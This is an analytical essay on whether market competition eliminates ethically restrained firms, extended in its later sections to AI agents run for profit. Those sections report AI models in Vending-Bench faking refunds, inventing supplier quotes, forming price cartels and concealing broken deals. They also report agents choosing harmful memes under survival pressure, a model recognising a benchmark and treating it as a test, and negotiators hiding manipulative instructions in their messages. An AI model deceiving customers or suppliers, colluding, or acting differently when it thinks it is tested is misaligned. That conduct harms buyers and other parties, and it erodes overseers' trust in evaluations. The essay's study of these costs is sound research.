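Adding a capital market changes the outcome again. If every investor has correct expectations and cares only about returns, nobody funds a firm that will earn less than the maximum profit, so Alder never opens. Blume and Easley note that no real selection occurs in this case. If investors disagree about which firms will do well, some may back a firm that doesn't maximize profit. In several of the examples, these mistaken investors don't lose their wealth. Their wealth can even grow, and they can keep such a firm in business indefinitely.

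This can happen because the markets in those examples are incomplete, meaning that investors can't trade on every possible future event. But Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000, and Blume and Easley later confirmed, that in complete markets wealth eventually passes to investors with accurate beliefs, if all investors are equally patient and the economy's total output stays within bounds. Someone with a mistaken forecast pays too much for claims on events that are rarer than she thinks, and better forecasters sell them to her. A more patient investor can sometimes make up for a poor forecast by saving more.

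An investor who buys shares in Alder expecting a 12% return, when it will pay 9%, is making this kind of mistake. Another investor may know about the 9% and accept it, buying candour as other people buy cars. If she gives up 3% of her wealth each year for candour and spends 2% on herself, she does no worse than a neighbour who spends 5% on himself. Alder's best protection in a complete market is therefore investors who know what its restraint costs them and spend little enough on themselves to afford it.

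### How competition lowers what owners will pay

Owners can cut back on ethical conduct long before they run out of money. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumes that owners value ethical conduct but treat it as a normal good, buying more of it when they are richer. If a rival cuts its costs by cheating and lowers its prices, a scrupulous owner has to lower hers too, so her income falls and she spends less on ethical conduct. Shleifer notes that his analysis is closely related to Becker's. In the example above, Alder's owners might spend 3 points on candour when their rent is 4, but only 1 point when it is 2, though they could still afford more.

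His examples are child labour, corruption, high executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial activities of universities. He doesn't deny that greed plays a part, but argues that competition explains why such practices spread. Corruption shows this most clearly. Competition between firms spreads bribes that reduce a firm's taxes, because they lower its costs and neither the firm nor the official reports a deal from which both gain. It doesn't spread bribes that officials demand for permits a firm was already entitled to, since these raise the firm's costs and give it a reason to complain.

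During the technology bubble of the late 1990s, firms that inflated their earnings could raise money more cheaply, and Shleifer suggests that some young companies might not have survived without creative accounting. If Birch's inflated accounts let it raise capital at 6% while Alder pays 8%, honesty costs Alder an extra 2 percentage points a year, even before its agent deals with any borrowers.

Shleifer considers three remedies and expects little from any of them when competition is strong. Public opinion might eventually reward ethical firms, but a subcontractor that refuses to employ children can't wait for shoppers to change their minds. Moral persuasion works mainly on companies that earn rents, such as Nike with its famous brand. Regulation often fails because competitors save money by ignoring it, especially where enforcement is weak.

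Even so, he concludes that competition is likely to promote ethical conduct in the long run. Competition drives innovation and growth, and richer societies will pay more for ethical behaviour, through private purchases and government enforcement. He adds that as people get richer, their ethical views also become more universal and cooperative and less tribal.

Growth is slow, however, and its benefits may not reach the owners who have to pay for restraint. At 2% a year, average incomes take about 35 years to double, while managers who copy their rivals can delete an instruction within a few years. Free entry can also hold Alder's gross return at 8% however rich the country becomes. Growth can still give borrowers more money to spend on an honest lender and governments more to spend on enforcement. Shleifer's reply is about raising R, p and F in the net cost of restraint, but he does not estimate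 the size of either effect.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) argue in *The Morality of Markets* that competition does not generally erode suppliers' morals. In their model, intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge their conduct by its consequences, and it leaves the behaviour of profitable suppliers unchanged. But it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits, who may therefore need protection. If they are right, competition threatens lenders with unusually demanding constraints more than ordinary profitable lenders with moderate ones.

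### Conditions for elimination

A market should be expected to eliminate restrained firms, and not merely shrink them, when all of these conditions hold:

- Restraint has a positive net cost, and this cost persists as customers learn and the number of unrestrained firms grows.
- Firms without the constraint can enter freely, and they keep entering until the gross return barely covers the cost of capital. The restrained firms have no niche, brand or licence that protects a rent.
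- Restrained firms depend on lenders or shareholders who demand the full market return and won't knowingly accept less.
- Some unrestrained owners are as frugal as the most frugal restrained ones, and reinvest their profits in the same business.
- Unrestrained firms can keep their profitable conduct as they expand, despite changes in staff or in the underlying AI model.
- Restrained firms can't impose larger losses on their rivals than they bear themselves, either because the market has too many firms or because their restraint only sends customers elsewhere.

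## What happened to ethical firms and conduct in human markets

### Whether firms with costly preferences close

Employers who give up profit to act on a prejudice offer a test of whether markets remove firms that put other aims ahead of profit. Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (2002), in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*, compared plants that employed different shares of women. Among plants with a lot of market power, those that employed a larger share of women were more profitable. Becker's theory of discrimination predicts this if women were paid less than their work was worth and prejudiced employers still avoided hiring them.

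Even so, plants with fewer women did not grow significantly more slowly over five years, and Hellerstein and colleagues found little evidence that unprejudiced owners bought them.

This counts against quick elimination, but it doesn't rule out a slow decline. The plants in question had market power, so they probably earned rents that could cover the cost of prejudice. Five years is also a short period. A plant that grows by 3% a year is 9% smaller after five years than one that grows by 5%, and a single lost contract could hide that difference.

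*Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) examined what keeps producers open, using industries where prices and quantities could be observed separately. Earlier studies usually had only revenue, which can mislead. Suppose two bakeries each make 1,000 loaves a day with the same staff and ovens, but one charges $3 a loaf and the other $4. Measured by revenue, the second looks a third more productive, but only because it is better liked or has fewer rivals nearby. Foster and colleagues found that efficiency and demand affect survival separately, and that studies based on revenue had understated both effects. A working-paper version adds that new businesses may therefore be displacing rivals that are less profitable but no less productive.

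Borrowers who prefer a candid lender could keep Alder in business even if its costs are higher than Birch's. But demand also protects a firm whose customers like its misconduct.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State requires emissions tests and fixes their price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. The licensed private garages that do the tests can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. The driver avoids a repair bill and the garage keeps a customer, while people nearby breathe the exhaust.

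Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher, after controlling for neighbourhood, mileage, age, make and model. Because only 7% of cars failed, that increase amounts to roughly one failure in eighty becoming a pass. Bennett and colleagues estimate that local competition accounted for at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

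Garages had a financial reason to be lenient. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and when they left, the garage lost repair and servicing work worth more than the test fee. Repairs and servicing on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200 a year, about half of which was gross margin for the garage.

Crowded areas might simply have had cleaner cars, but several comparisons make this unlikely:

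- Some facilities test only the vehicles of their own organization, such as a police department or a utility. They have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby.
- Owners of luxury cars switch garages less often than other drivers. Competition had no detectable effect on their pass rates.
- Mechanics can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this also resets sensors that need many miles of driving to become ready again. The rules allowed two unready sensors in cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one in later models. Each competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

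The last comparison is the most convincing, because it is hard to see why the actual condition of cars would depend on nearby garages for model years up to 2000 but not for later ones. Bennett and colleagues still caution that they can't be sure the relationship is causal, since garages aren't randomly located across the state.

New garages responded most strongly to competition. With no competitor nearby, they were stricter than established garages, but each competitor raised their pass rate by 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for established ones. Of the new garages, 40% stopped testing within a year and another 34% in the second year. The study doesn't establish whether strict newcomers closed more often than lenient ones, which would be needed to tell whether competition drove the strict ones out. Strict garages didn't disappear, though. Of the garages that had a neighbouring competitor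 at some point, 9.1% were in the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 10.9% of those that never had one.

A similar pattern appears among carmakers. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found more cheating where competition was fiercer. The research combined data on actual emissions, prices, the strictness of standards and the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead.

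### Hospitals that moved patients up the list

Until March 2002, American patients waiting for a liver moved up the list if they were in intensive care. A transplant centre could therefore help its own patient by admitting her to intensive care even if she didn't need it. Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, recounts press reports that some "intensive care" patients at the University of Illinois spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, fined the university $2 million.

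The reform based priority on blood tests, which are much harder to manipulate, and no longer counted intensive care. Snyder compared the year before with the year after in 50 areas, 23 of which had only one transplant centre. In those 23, the share of transplant patients who came from intensive care fell from 13.8% to 10.4%. In areas with several centres, it fell from 26.8% to 14.1%. Patients across the country were slightly sicker on average after the reform, so better health can't explain the drop. Before the reform, intensive care patients were also less ill in areas with several centres than in areas with one, but this difference disappeared afterwards.

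These hospitals had professional codes of ethics, and many areas had only two or three such hospitals. But a hospital that admitted patients honestly would have lost livers to neighbours that didn't. All the hospitals could have been better off if they had been able to bind one another to honest admissions.

Snyder found no evidence that the practice sent livers to the wrong people. Each centre seems to have used it to move its sickest patients up the waiting list, so the effects largely cancelled out, although the unnecessary intensive care was still costly. He doesn't claim that competition caused the practice, because areas with several centres may differ in other ways. The abrupt drop in intensive care admissions when the rule changed does show that hospitals altered their conduct without any of them having to close.

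### Where competition goes with better conduct

Fernández-Kranz and Santaló (2010), in *When Necessity Becomes a Virtue*, found the opposite relationship. Firms in more competitive industries had better ratings for corporate social responsibility, which covers voluntary efforts to benefit workers, communities, the environment and others. They also polluted less. To check that competition affected conduct and not the reverse, the researchers used import tariffs, which affect how much foreign competition an industry faces but don't depend on how any one firm behaves. Ratings rose where tariff changes had let in more imports.

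Two later studies agree. *Does product market competition foster corporate social responsibility?* finds that domestic companies did more for social responsibility in response to large tariff cuts in American manufacturing between 1992 and 2005. *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* covers 48 countries from 2002 to 2015 and finds that firms did more after competition intensified, especially in countries whose social norms favour such efforts.

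All three interpret this as strategy. A manufacturer that can't match the prices of foreign rivals can try to stand out in another way, or build better relations with its workers, suppliers and customers. In that case restraint pays for itself, and its net cost is zero or negative. The studies then tell us little about restraint that loses money, such as refusing to pass a dirty car. Ratings also depend on what outsiders can see, and a garage that erases fault codes might score very well. (The pollution figures are less open to this objection.)

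Fernández-Kranz and Santaló also found that conduct varied more among firms in the same industry when competition was stronger. This resembles the stable mixture described earlier. Average conduct may therefore improve even if some firms' conduct doesn't.

### Laboratory markets

Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) let participants in an experiment take money in exchange for the death of a healthy mouse that a laboratory no longer needed. If they refused, the mouse lived. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less. Other participants traded in markets, in pairs or larger groups. If a buyer and a seller made a deal, they split the proceeds and the mouse was killed. These participants were substantially more willing to let it die.

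In the University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk suggests that traders share their guilt and can tell themselves that someone else will make the deal if they don't. But according to figures quoted in *Markets Tempt*, 22% of traders in pairs and 24% in the larger markets never made a deal, while 27% of those who decided alone refused even €50. The market seems to have lowered the price at which people gave in more than it changed the share who never did.

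Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, reject the conclusion that markets erode morals and argue that the results support the opposite. At the least, the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition, because the market also adds a partner and a negotiation.

The mouse market also had no ethical product for sale. Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao (2015) added one in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* Sellers could offer a cheap product that harmed a bystander or a more expensive one that did not. In Switzerland, many buyers kept paying extra to avoid the harm, even when more sellers competed. In China, harmful products were more common, although participants there showed just as much concern for others when they chose individually. In both countries, people showed less concern in the market. A loan market is more like this experiment than the one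 with mice, if applicants can tell Alder from Birch.

Experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour differ in both their results and their designs. In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues had 45 teams each design an online experiment to test this, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs, about 400 to each. Twenty-three teams measured cheating or deception, nine measured donations to charity, nine measured generosity to other participants, and four chose something else.

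On average, competition worsened conduct by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If conduct follows a bell curve, this moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. A randomly chosen participant under competition would have behaved worse than a randomly chosen participant from the other condition about 52% of the time.

Results varied between designs by more than chance can explain. With 400 people in each design, an estimate would typically miss the true effect by about 0.11 standard deviations, but the true effects themselves varied by about 0.17. Random assignment rules out differences between participants, and Huber and colleagues analysed all 45 data sets in the same way, so the variation must come from the designs. Teams made people compete in different ways and measured different kinds of conduct, so they were in effect answering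 different questions. If the true effects also follow a bell curve, about three designs in ten would show that competition improves conduct, however many people took part. The other teams' ratings of each design's quality did not explain the differences.

This makes it risky to generalize from any single experiment, including the one with mice. The effect of competition in a particular market can also be larger than the small average effect.

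### Whether the customer wants the misconduct

Birch and the lenient garages both profit from misconduct, but the garages' customers want the false pass and may go elsewhere if they don't get it. Birch's applicant is the victim of the misconduct and might leave if she understood what was happening.

Better information therefore reduces Birch's gain, but when drivers learn which garages are lenient, the strict ones lose more business. Customers who want the misconduct also have no reason to pay extra for restraint, so R in the net cost is zero at best.

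A lender like Alder might win customers by being candid about prices, but honesty about applicants' incomes would mostly drive them away. Suppose an applicant who earns $40,000 asks a lender's agent to put $60,000 on the form. Alder's agent refuses and Birch's complies. She gets her loan from Birch, which earns a fee and sells the loan to investors, who bear the loss if she can't repay. The investors weren't part of the conversation, so they couldn't protect themselves by walking away.

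The field evidence fits this distinction. Misconduct increased with the number of competitors when the customer gained and the possible victims were outsiders, as with car exhaust and places on the liver transplant list. Competition was associated with better conduct when firms could show that conduct to people whose goodwill they needed. But there are only a handful of studies, and none of the field studies varied who gained from the misconduct while holding the market constant.

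The studies also differ in which route of decline they can detect.

| Study | Who gains from the conduct | Who bears the cost | What the study tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellerstein and colleagues | Prejudiced owners | Women they don't hire, and the owners' own profits | Growth and takeovers |
| Bennett and colleagues | Garage and driver | People who breathe the exhaust | Conduct, with some data on entry and exit |
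| Snyder | Centre and its own patient | Patients of other centres, if they lose their place | Conduct |
| Falk and Szech | Buyer and seller | The mouse | Conduct |
| Bartling, Weber and Yao | Buyer and seller of the cheap product | A bystander | Conduct and prices |

Only Hellerstein and colleagues tested whether firms with a costly preference lose ground, and they found no sign of it over five years. Foster and colleagues studied firm survival, but not ethics. The other studies examined how people and firms behave while they are in the market. Their findings are compatible with imitation but don't prove it, because no one observed a garage copying its neighbour. Two garages may independently become lenient because each fears losing drivers, or a lenient newcomer may replace a strict garage that closed.

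Firms' conduct also changed much faster than the mix of firms in the market. Hospitals cut intensive care admissions as soon as the rule changed, while only about a fifth of New York's garages stopped testing over four years, and many of those that stopped were newcomers.

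## Which ethical constraints cost an AI agent money

Garages in New York lost repair work when they failed a car at inspection, because drivers wanted their cars to pass. Ethical constraints can cost an AI agent's principal money in several other ways, and the loss depends on what each constraint forbids.

| Source of the cost | Example for a lender | What reduces the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gains taken from the other party | The agent won't hide a fee, invent a rival offer or ignore a valid refund claim | Customers and suppliers who check, or who come back |
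| Collusion | It won't agree on a minimum interest rate with a rival's agent | Rivals who would have broken the agreement anyway |
| Business refused | It won't sell payday loans | Another use for the same capital |
| Checking | It reads every complaint before it answers | Cheaper and faster models |
| Needless refusals | It turns away honest applicants who resemble fraudsters | Clearer instructions and better judgement |
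| Exposure to exploitation | It believes a broker who is lying | Scepticism, which doesn't require dishonesty |

The cost of refusing a whole line of business is easy to overstate. Suppose Alder could put $10 million into payday loans and earn 9% a year after losses, or $900,000. If it puts the money into car loans at 7% instead, it earns $700,000, so refusing to make payday loans costs it $200,000 a year, not $900,000.

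Needless refusals and gullibility lose money without protecting anyone. An honest model may also have these flaws, so it is hard to measure the cost of ethics by comparing models' earnings. A manager may blame ethics for the loss, but Alder could remove both flaws without letting its agent cheat anyone.

### A vending machine run for profit

The longest series of such comparisons comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for one year. The model looks for wholesalers, orders by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and answers complaints. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model goes more than ten days in a row without paying. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms after agreeing on them, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask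 for refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The instructions tell the model to maximize its profits and say that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. The principal in this simulation therefore sets no ethical limits, and any restraint the model shows comes from its developer's training. Andon Labs built the benchmark to test reliability over long periods, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* classes it that way, so the evidence about ethics is a by-product.

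In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored on its own balance.

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017.59 in the solo version, beating the previous best of $5,478.16 by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, Opus 4.6 reached that total partly by telling a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't, and by deceiving suppliers about what it had bought before. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that avoiding refunds saved it hundreds of dollars and that one lie to a supplier got it a 40% price cut. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in the arena, Opus 4.6 organized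 a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

Cheating may not be the reason Opus 4.6 set a record. The model was also newer and more capable than the ones it beat, and among later models, cheating and winning no longer went together.

### Better-behaved models that earned more, and less

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met Opus 4.7 in the arena and made more money. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid them all and Opus 4.7 paid none. Opus 4.7 also invented quotes from other suppliers, whereas the prices GPT-5.5 cited were real. (GPT-5.5 did join some price cartels, so its record wasn't spotless.)

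When each model ran a machine alone, the order was reversed. Andon Labs lists Opus 4.7 at $10,937 and GPT-5.5 at $7,524, so Opus 4.7, the model that cheated, earned 45% more. It could invent quotes and ignore refund claims in both settings, so these tactics don't explain why it won in one and lost in the other.

Opus 4.8 seemed to show that ethics is expensive. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception of earlier Claude models, only some price-fixing, and much lower earnings. But the money went elsewhere:

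- Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it spent over $9,000 on a "membership".
- It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.
- It often left the machine mostly empty.
- In the arena, where customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, it priced Coke well above its rivals and kept the price there after sales had stopped.

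The same model did much better at a lower reasoning setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to condense its records more often and lost track of things. Nothing suggests that its ethics changed with the setting, so something other than ethics caused a large part of the loss.

Honesty need not make an agent gullible, since an agent can refuse to pay a stranger in advance without lying. GPT-5.5 gave honest quotes and still had a respectable balance, and GPT-5.1 also trusted suppliers too much, paying $2.40 for cans of soda according to Futurism. Training that discourages lying could in principle also make an agent slower to suspect lies, in which case half of the loss to suppliers might be a cost of ethics.

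Opus 4.8's restraint was also fragile. When it declined to collude, it mentioned possible punishment more than right and wrong in its reasoning. In one game it decided that the rules allowed price coordination, agreed to a deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. An agent like this will drop its restraint wherever it expects no serious penalty.

Claude Fable 5 cheated more than Opus 4.8 in business simulations, but didn't profit from it when the two competed. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that in five games against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing and finished behind both. GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation to collude. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. That difference is suggestive, but two models with the same tendency to collude would differ by at least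 that much about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to make a deal, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

### Who won when Opus 5 competed

The next model, Claude Opus 5, competed in the arena in July 2026 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Japanese site TechFeed gives about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* also names GPT-5.6 Sol as the winner. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, $11,182. But Opus 5 earned that amount without competitors, and Andon Labs lists it on the solo leaderboard as $11,181.87.

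The confusion matters because it makes the model that cheated more look like the clear winner, when it narrowly lost. Opus 5 invented quotes, broke eleven truces with its rivals, and ended a deal with Kimi K3 but hid this from it for a week. It also offered rivals wholesale discounts if they followed its retail prices. Kimi K3 broke one truce. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and it proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then sold them at $2.14.

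By September, two newer OpenAI models led the solo leaderboard. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer, never lied, while GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

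| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Reported conduct, alone or in the arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, ignored refund claims, colluded in all six arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
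| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid refunds, broke two truces |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented quotes, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Faked a refund, deceived suppliers, colluded |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds, joined some cartels |

Models that dealt honestly with suppliers appear at both the top and bottom of the table. Each balance is an average of only five or six runs, and the balances vary a lot (±$2,094 for Opus 5), so the order in the middle could easily change. Differences in the models' general ability seem to matter much more than any effect of ethics. A very capable agent may also have less reason to lie, because it can find a cheaper supplier instead of inventing one.

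Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. It also earned $1,947 less than Opus 5 when each ran alone, but refusing to collude can't explain that gap, because a model running alone has no competitors to collude with.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recognized the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were test questions. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Such suspicion can make a model behave worse or better. Fable 5 sometimes reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were simulated, while another model might behave better because it expects to be graded.

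### What the refunds, quotes and cartels were worth

Some costs can be estimated from transactions. TechRepublic reports that across six arena games, GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds and Opus 5 paid $8.54. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a game, or 1.5% of a final balance of $7,400. In the growth model, losing 1.5% of the year's final balance means a net cost of about 1.5 points. At that cost, restrained firms would take about 150 years to fall from 90% of the market to 50% through growth alone.

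Even this is probably too high for a real business. Opus 5 ignored refund emails in one game after reasoning that there was no clear penalty, but a real customer can dispute the card payment, write a bad review or shop elsewhere. On the other hand, a faulty can of soda costs a couple of dollars, and refunds would be a much larger share of earnings for an airline or a clothes shop.

Lying to suppliers can be worth more. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. If the machine sells ten sodas a day, saving 35 cents on each adds up to almost $1,280 a year, about 14% of Opus 5.5's average balance.

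But the lie is worth only what it gained over the best honest alternative. The new supplier was evidently able to sell at $1.00 and might have agreed if Opus 5.5 had asked, or had shown it a real quote. Nobody can tell whether the lie was worth 35 cents or nothing without a second negotiation that differs only in the lie. Suppliers in the simulation also can't share information afterwards, whereas Alder's agent would face brokers and funders who deal with many lenders and may discover that a quote was false.

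Refusing to collude is different because a firm outside a cartel benefits from the cartel's high prices. Suppose two AI agents each run a vending machine. Together they sell 100 sodas a day, each soda costs them $1.50, and customers buy the cheapest. If both agents charge $2.15, they split the sales and each earns a profit of $32.50 a day. If one charges $2.14, it sells all 100 and earns $64, while the other earns nothing. An agent that never agreed to keep the price at $2.15 can charge $2.14 without breaking a promise.

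But the other seller won't stay at $2.15 for long. If the two undercut each other down to $1.60, each earns $5 a day, so refusing to collude has cost $27.50. With ten machines, the other nine might keep their prices up even if one agent refuses to join them, and that agent would then benefit from the cartel too. A constraint against collusion therefore costs most in markets with very few sellers, and little where agreements soon break down, as they did in the July games. Firms that fix prices may also have to pay heavy fines, which further reduces the net cost of refusing.

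The arena results fit this picture loosely. In September, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude and finished with a combined $26,554. The three models in the July round, which agreed to truces and price floors, finished with about $17,600. The September models were mostly more capable, so the comparison doesn't show that collusion lost money, but agents can evidently earn well without it.

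### The cost of thinking before acting

Careful conduct also takes computation, which someone has to pay for. Soltes and Jung tested 20 models and found that agents charged for their thinking stopped reviewing refund requests. This can happen without any intent to cheat customers if an agent infers that reading a complaint costs money and brings none in. Opus 5 reasoned similarly that ignoring refund emails would save tokens as well as cash.

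What happens to unread claims depends on the default. Suppose the average claim is for $3, one claim in three is false, and a review costs $1.20. Paying every claim unread loses an average of $1 per claim to false ones, which is less than the cost of a review. A principal can therefore save money by stopping the reviews and still treat honest customers well. Rejecting every claim unread is cheaper still, but then honest customers bear the cost. The principal could settle the choice in advance by instructing the agent to pay small claims by default.

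Computation can cost more than refunds. Andon Labs puts the fees for a year of Vending-Bench at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. After these fees, Astra's lead shrinks from $1,087 to $381. The difference in fees is not a cost of honesty itself, but if careful models cost more to run, a small business may choose a careless one without considering its ethics.

Using a second model to check the first adds the cost of the checker's mistakes. *MemeEconomy* (the simulation in which agents post memes to Reddit forums for approval points) tested three large models as checkers that could block a post. GPT-5.1 caught a third of the harmful memes, and a third of the posts it blocked were acceptable. Qwen3-235B caught half of the harmful memes, but more than half of the posts it blocked were acceptable. A firm that used Qwen3-235B would pay for the checks and lose acceptable posts, and would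 still publish half of the harmful ones.

A small model trained on the simulation's own records made the right decision 97.5% of the time and would be cheap to run as a checker. But the developers haven't yet tested it with the harm labels hidden from its input, and its accuracy on two outside collections of memes was 78% and 58%. Needless refusals and the constraints that produce them will probably cost less as checkers improve, but these results don't show how soon.

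### Harm that agents expected to pay

An agent or its principal can also overestimate what restraint costs. *MemeEconomy* tested ten models on events such as a celebrity's arrest or a politician's mishap. For each event, each model chose a meme and a forum to post it in. The harmful options included slurs, mockery of disability and invented claims about public figures.

Each model worked under normal conditions and under survival pressure, where it had to reach a target to stay in the simulation. Pressure raised the share of harmful choices by 14.8 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 19.3). The share rose for every model, and GPT-5.1's went from 39% to 61%. The models chose more harmful memes starting in the first round, so they didn't learn to do this from losses or from successful rivals.

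Yet harmful memes were the worse choice on average in every event. In a sympathetic forum, they earned the highest basic reward in 70% of events, but moderators removed 30% of them. The models were told that removal was possible but not how the designers had set the rewards. They seem to have acted as if provocative content earns more, and to have done so more readily under pressure.

The designers chose these numbers, so the simulation can't show whether harm is profitable on real platforms. Suppose a harmful meme earns 1,000 points if it stays up and nothing if moderators remove it, while a harmless one always earns 800. If moderators remove 30% of harmful memes, a harmful meme earns 700 points on average, 100 less than the harmless one. If they remove 10%, it earns 900, which is 100 more. Varying the removal rate changed the size of pressure's effect but not its direction, so the evidence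 that the agents are ready to do harm is stronger than the evidence that harm loses money.

The reported correlation between harmless choices and success is 0.55 in the tournament that the least harmful agents won. This is weak evidence because there were only ten agents, and the 95% confidence interval, from about −0.12 to 0.88, includes zero. The published scores and harm rates give a higher correlation, about 0.88, so the reported figure presumably uses another measure of success. Even the higher correlation could reflect other differences between the models. The two that finished last, both from Google's Gemma family, chose harmful memes about nine times in ten, but they were also among the smaller models and might have done badly with any content.

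In a further test, three of the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves. They mentioned the harm more often in their reasoning, but their harmful choices rose by 9.1 points. A client who followed this advice would have acted less ethically and earned fewer approval points. Firms that make this mistake might eventually lose to competitors, but a manager at Birch who shares the model's belief about which choices are profitable has no reason to look for it.

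### Agents that bargain for individuals

Someone who has an AI agent sell her car may worry that a polite or honest agent will get her a worse price. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports on a competition in which people wrote instructions for agents, which then bargained with one another in well over 100,000 negotiations. Warm agents, which were friendly and showed interest in the other side, reached agreement more often. When they did, they tended to get a smaller share of the deal, while dominant agents got a larger one.

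Whether a warm agent earns a seller less than a dominant one depends on what happens when talks fail. Suppose a seller's car is worth $8,000 to her and $10,000 to each buyer. If she gains nothing when talks fail, a warm agent that closes 90% of its negotiations at $8,900 gains her $810 on average, while a dominant agent that closes 70% at $9,100 gains her $770. If another buyer is always waiting, the dominant agent is the better choice, because a failed negotiation only delays the sale.

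In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Some employees had asked their agent to bargain hard, and others had asked it to be friendly. The aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to the results, but people represented by a stronger model got better deals. With so few participants, small effects could have gone unnoticed. The participants were also colleagues trading household items, so they may have had less reason to bargain hard with one another than strangers would.

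Warmth is separate from honesty, since a charming agent can still lie about a car's accident record. Neither experiment isolated the effect of a ban on lying. In the negotiation competition, some successful tactics relied on concealment, and a few contestants hid instructions in their messages to manipulate the other agent. These tactics suggest that a strict rule of candour could cost an individual money, particularly when the other side can't inspect what it is buying, but they don't show how much.

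### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested the same model in the same market with and without a given ethical constraint. Vending-Bench compares models that differ in skill, caution and memory as well as honesty. *MemeEconomy* varied the pressure on a model but kept the warning about harmful content in every condition. Pilgrim and colleagues built a market for arithmetic answers in which they kept the model fixed and varied its prompts, but none of those prompts contained an ethical constraint.

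Experimenters could make the comparison in Vending-Bench. One group of agents would get the usual instructions plus a sentence forbidding false quotes to suppliers. The other would get the same instructions plus a neutral sentence of the same length, since longer prompts can affect cost. The model should be one that invents quotes without such a rule, such as Opus 5.5, because a rule against lying can't change the earnings of a model that never lies. The experimenters would also have to read the emails to check that the constrained agents obeyed.

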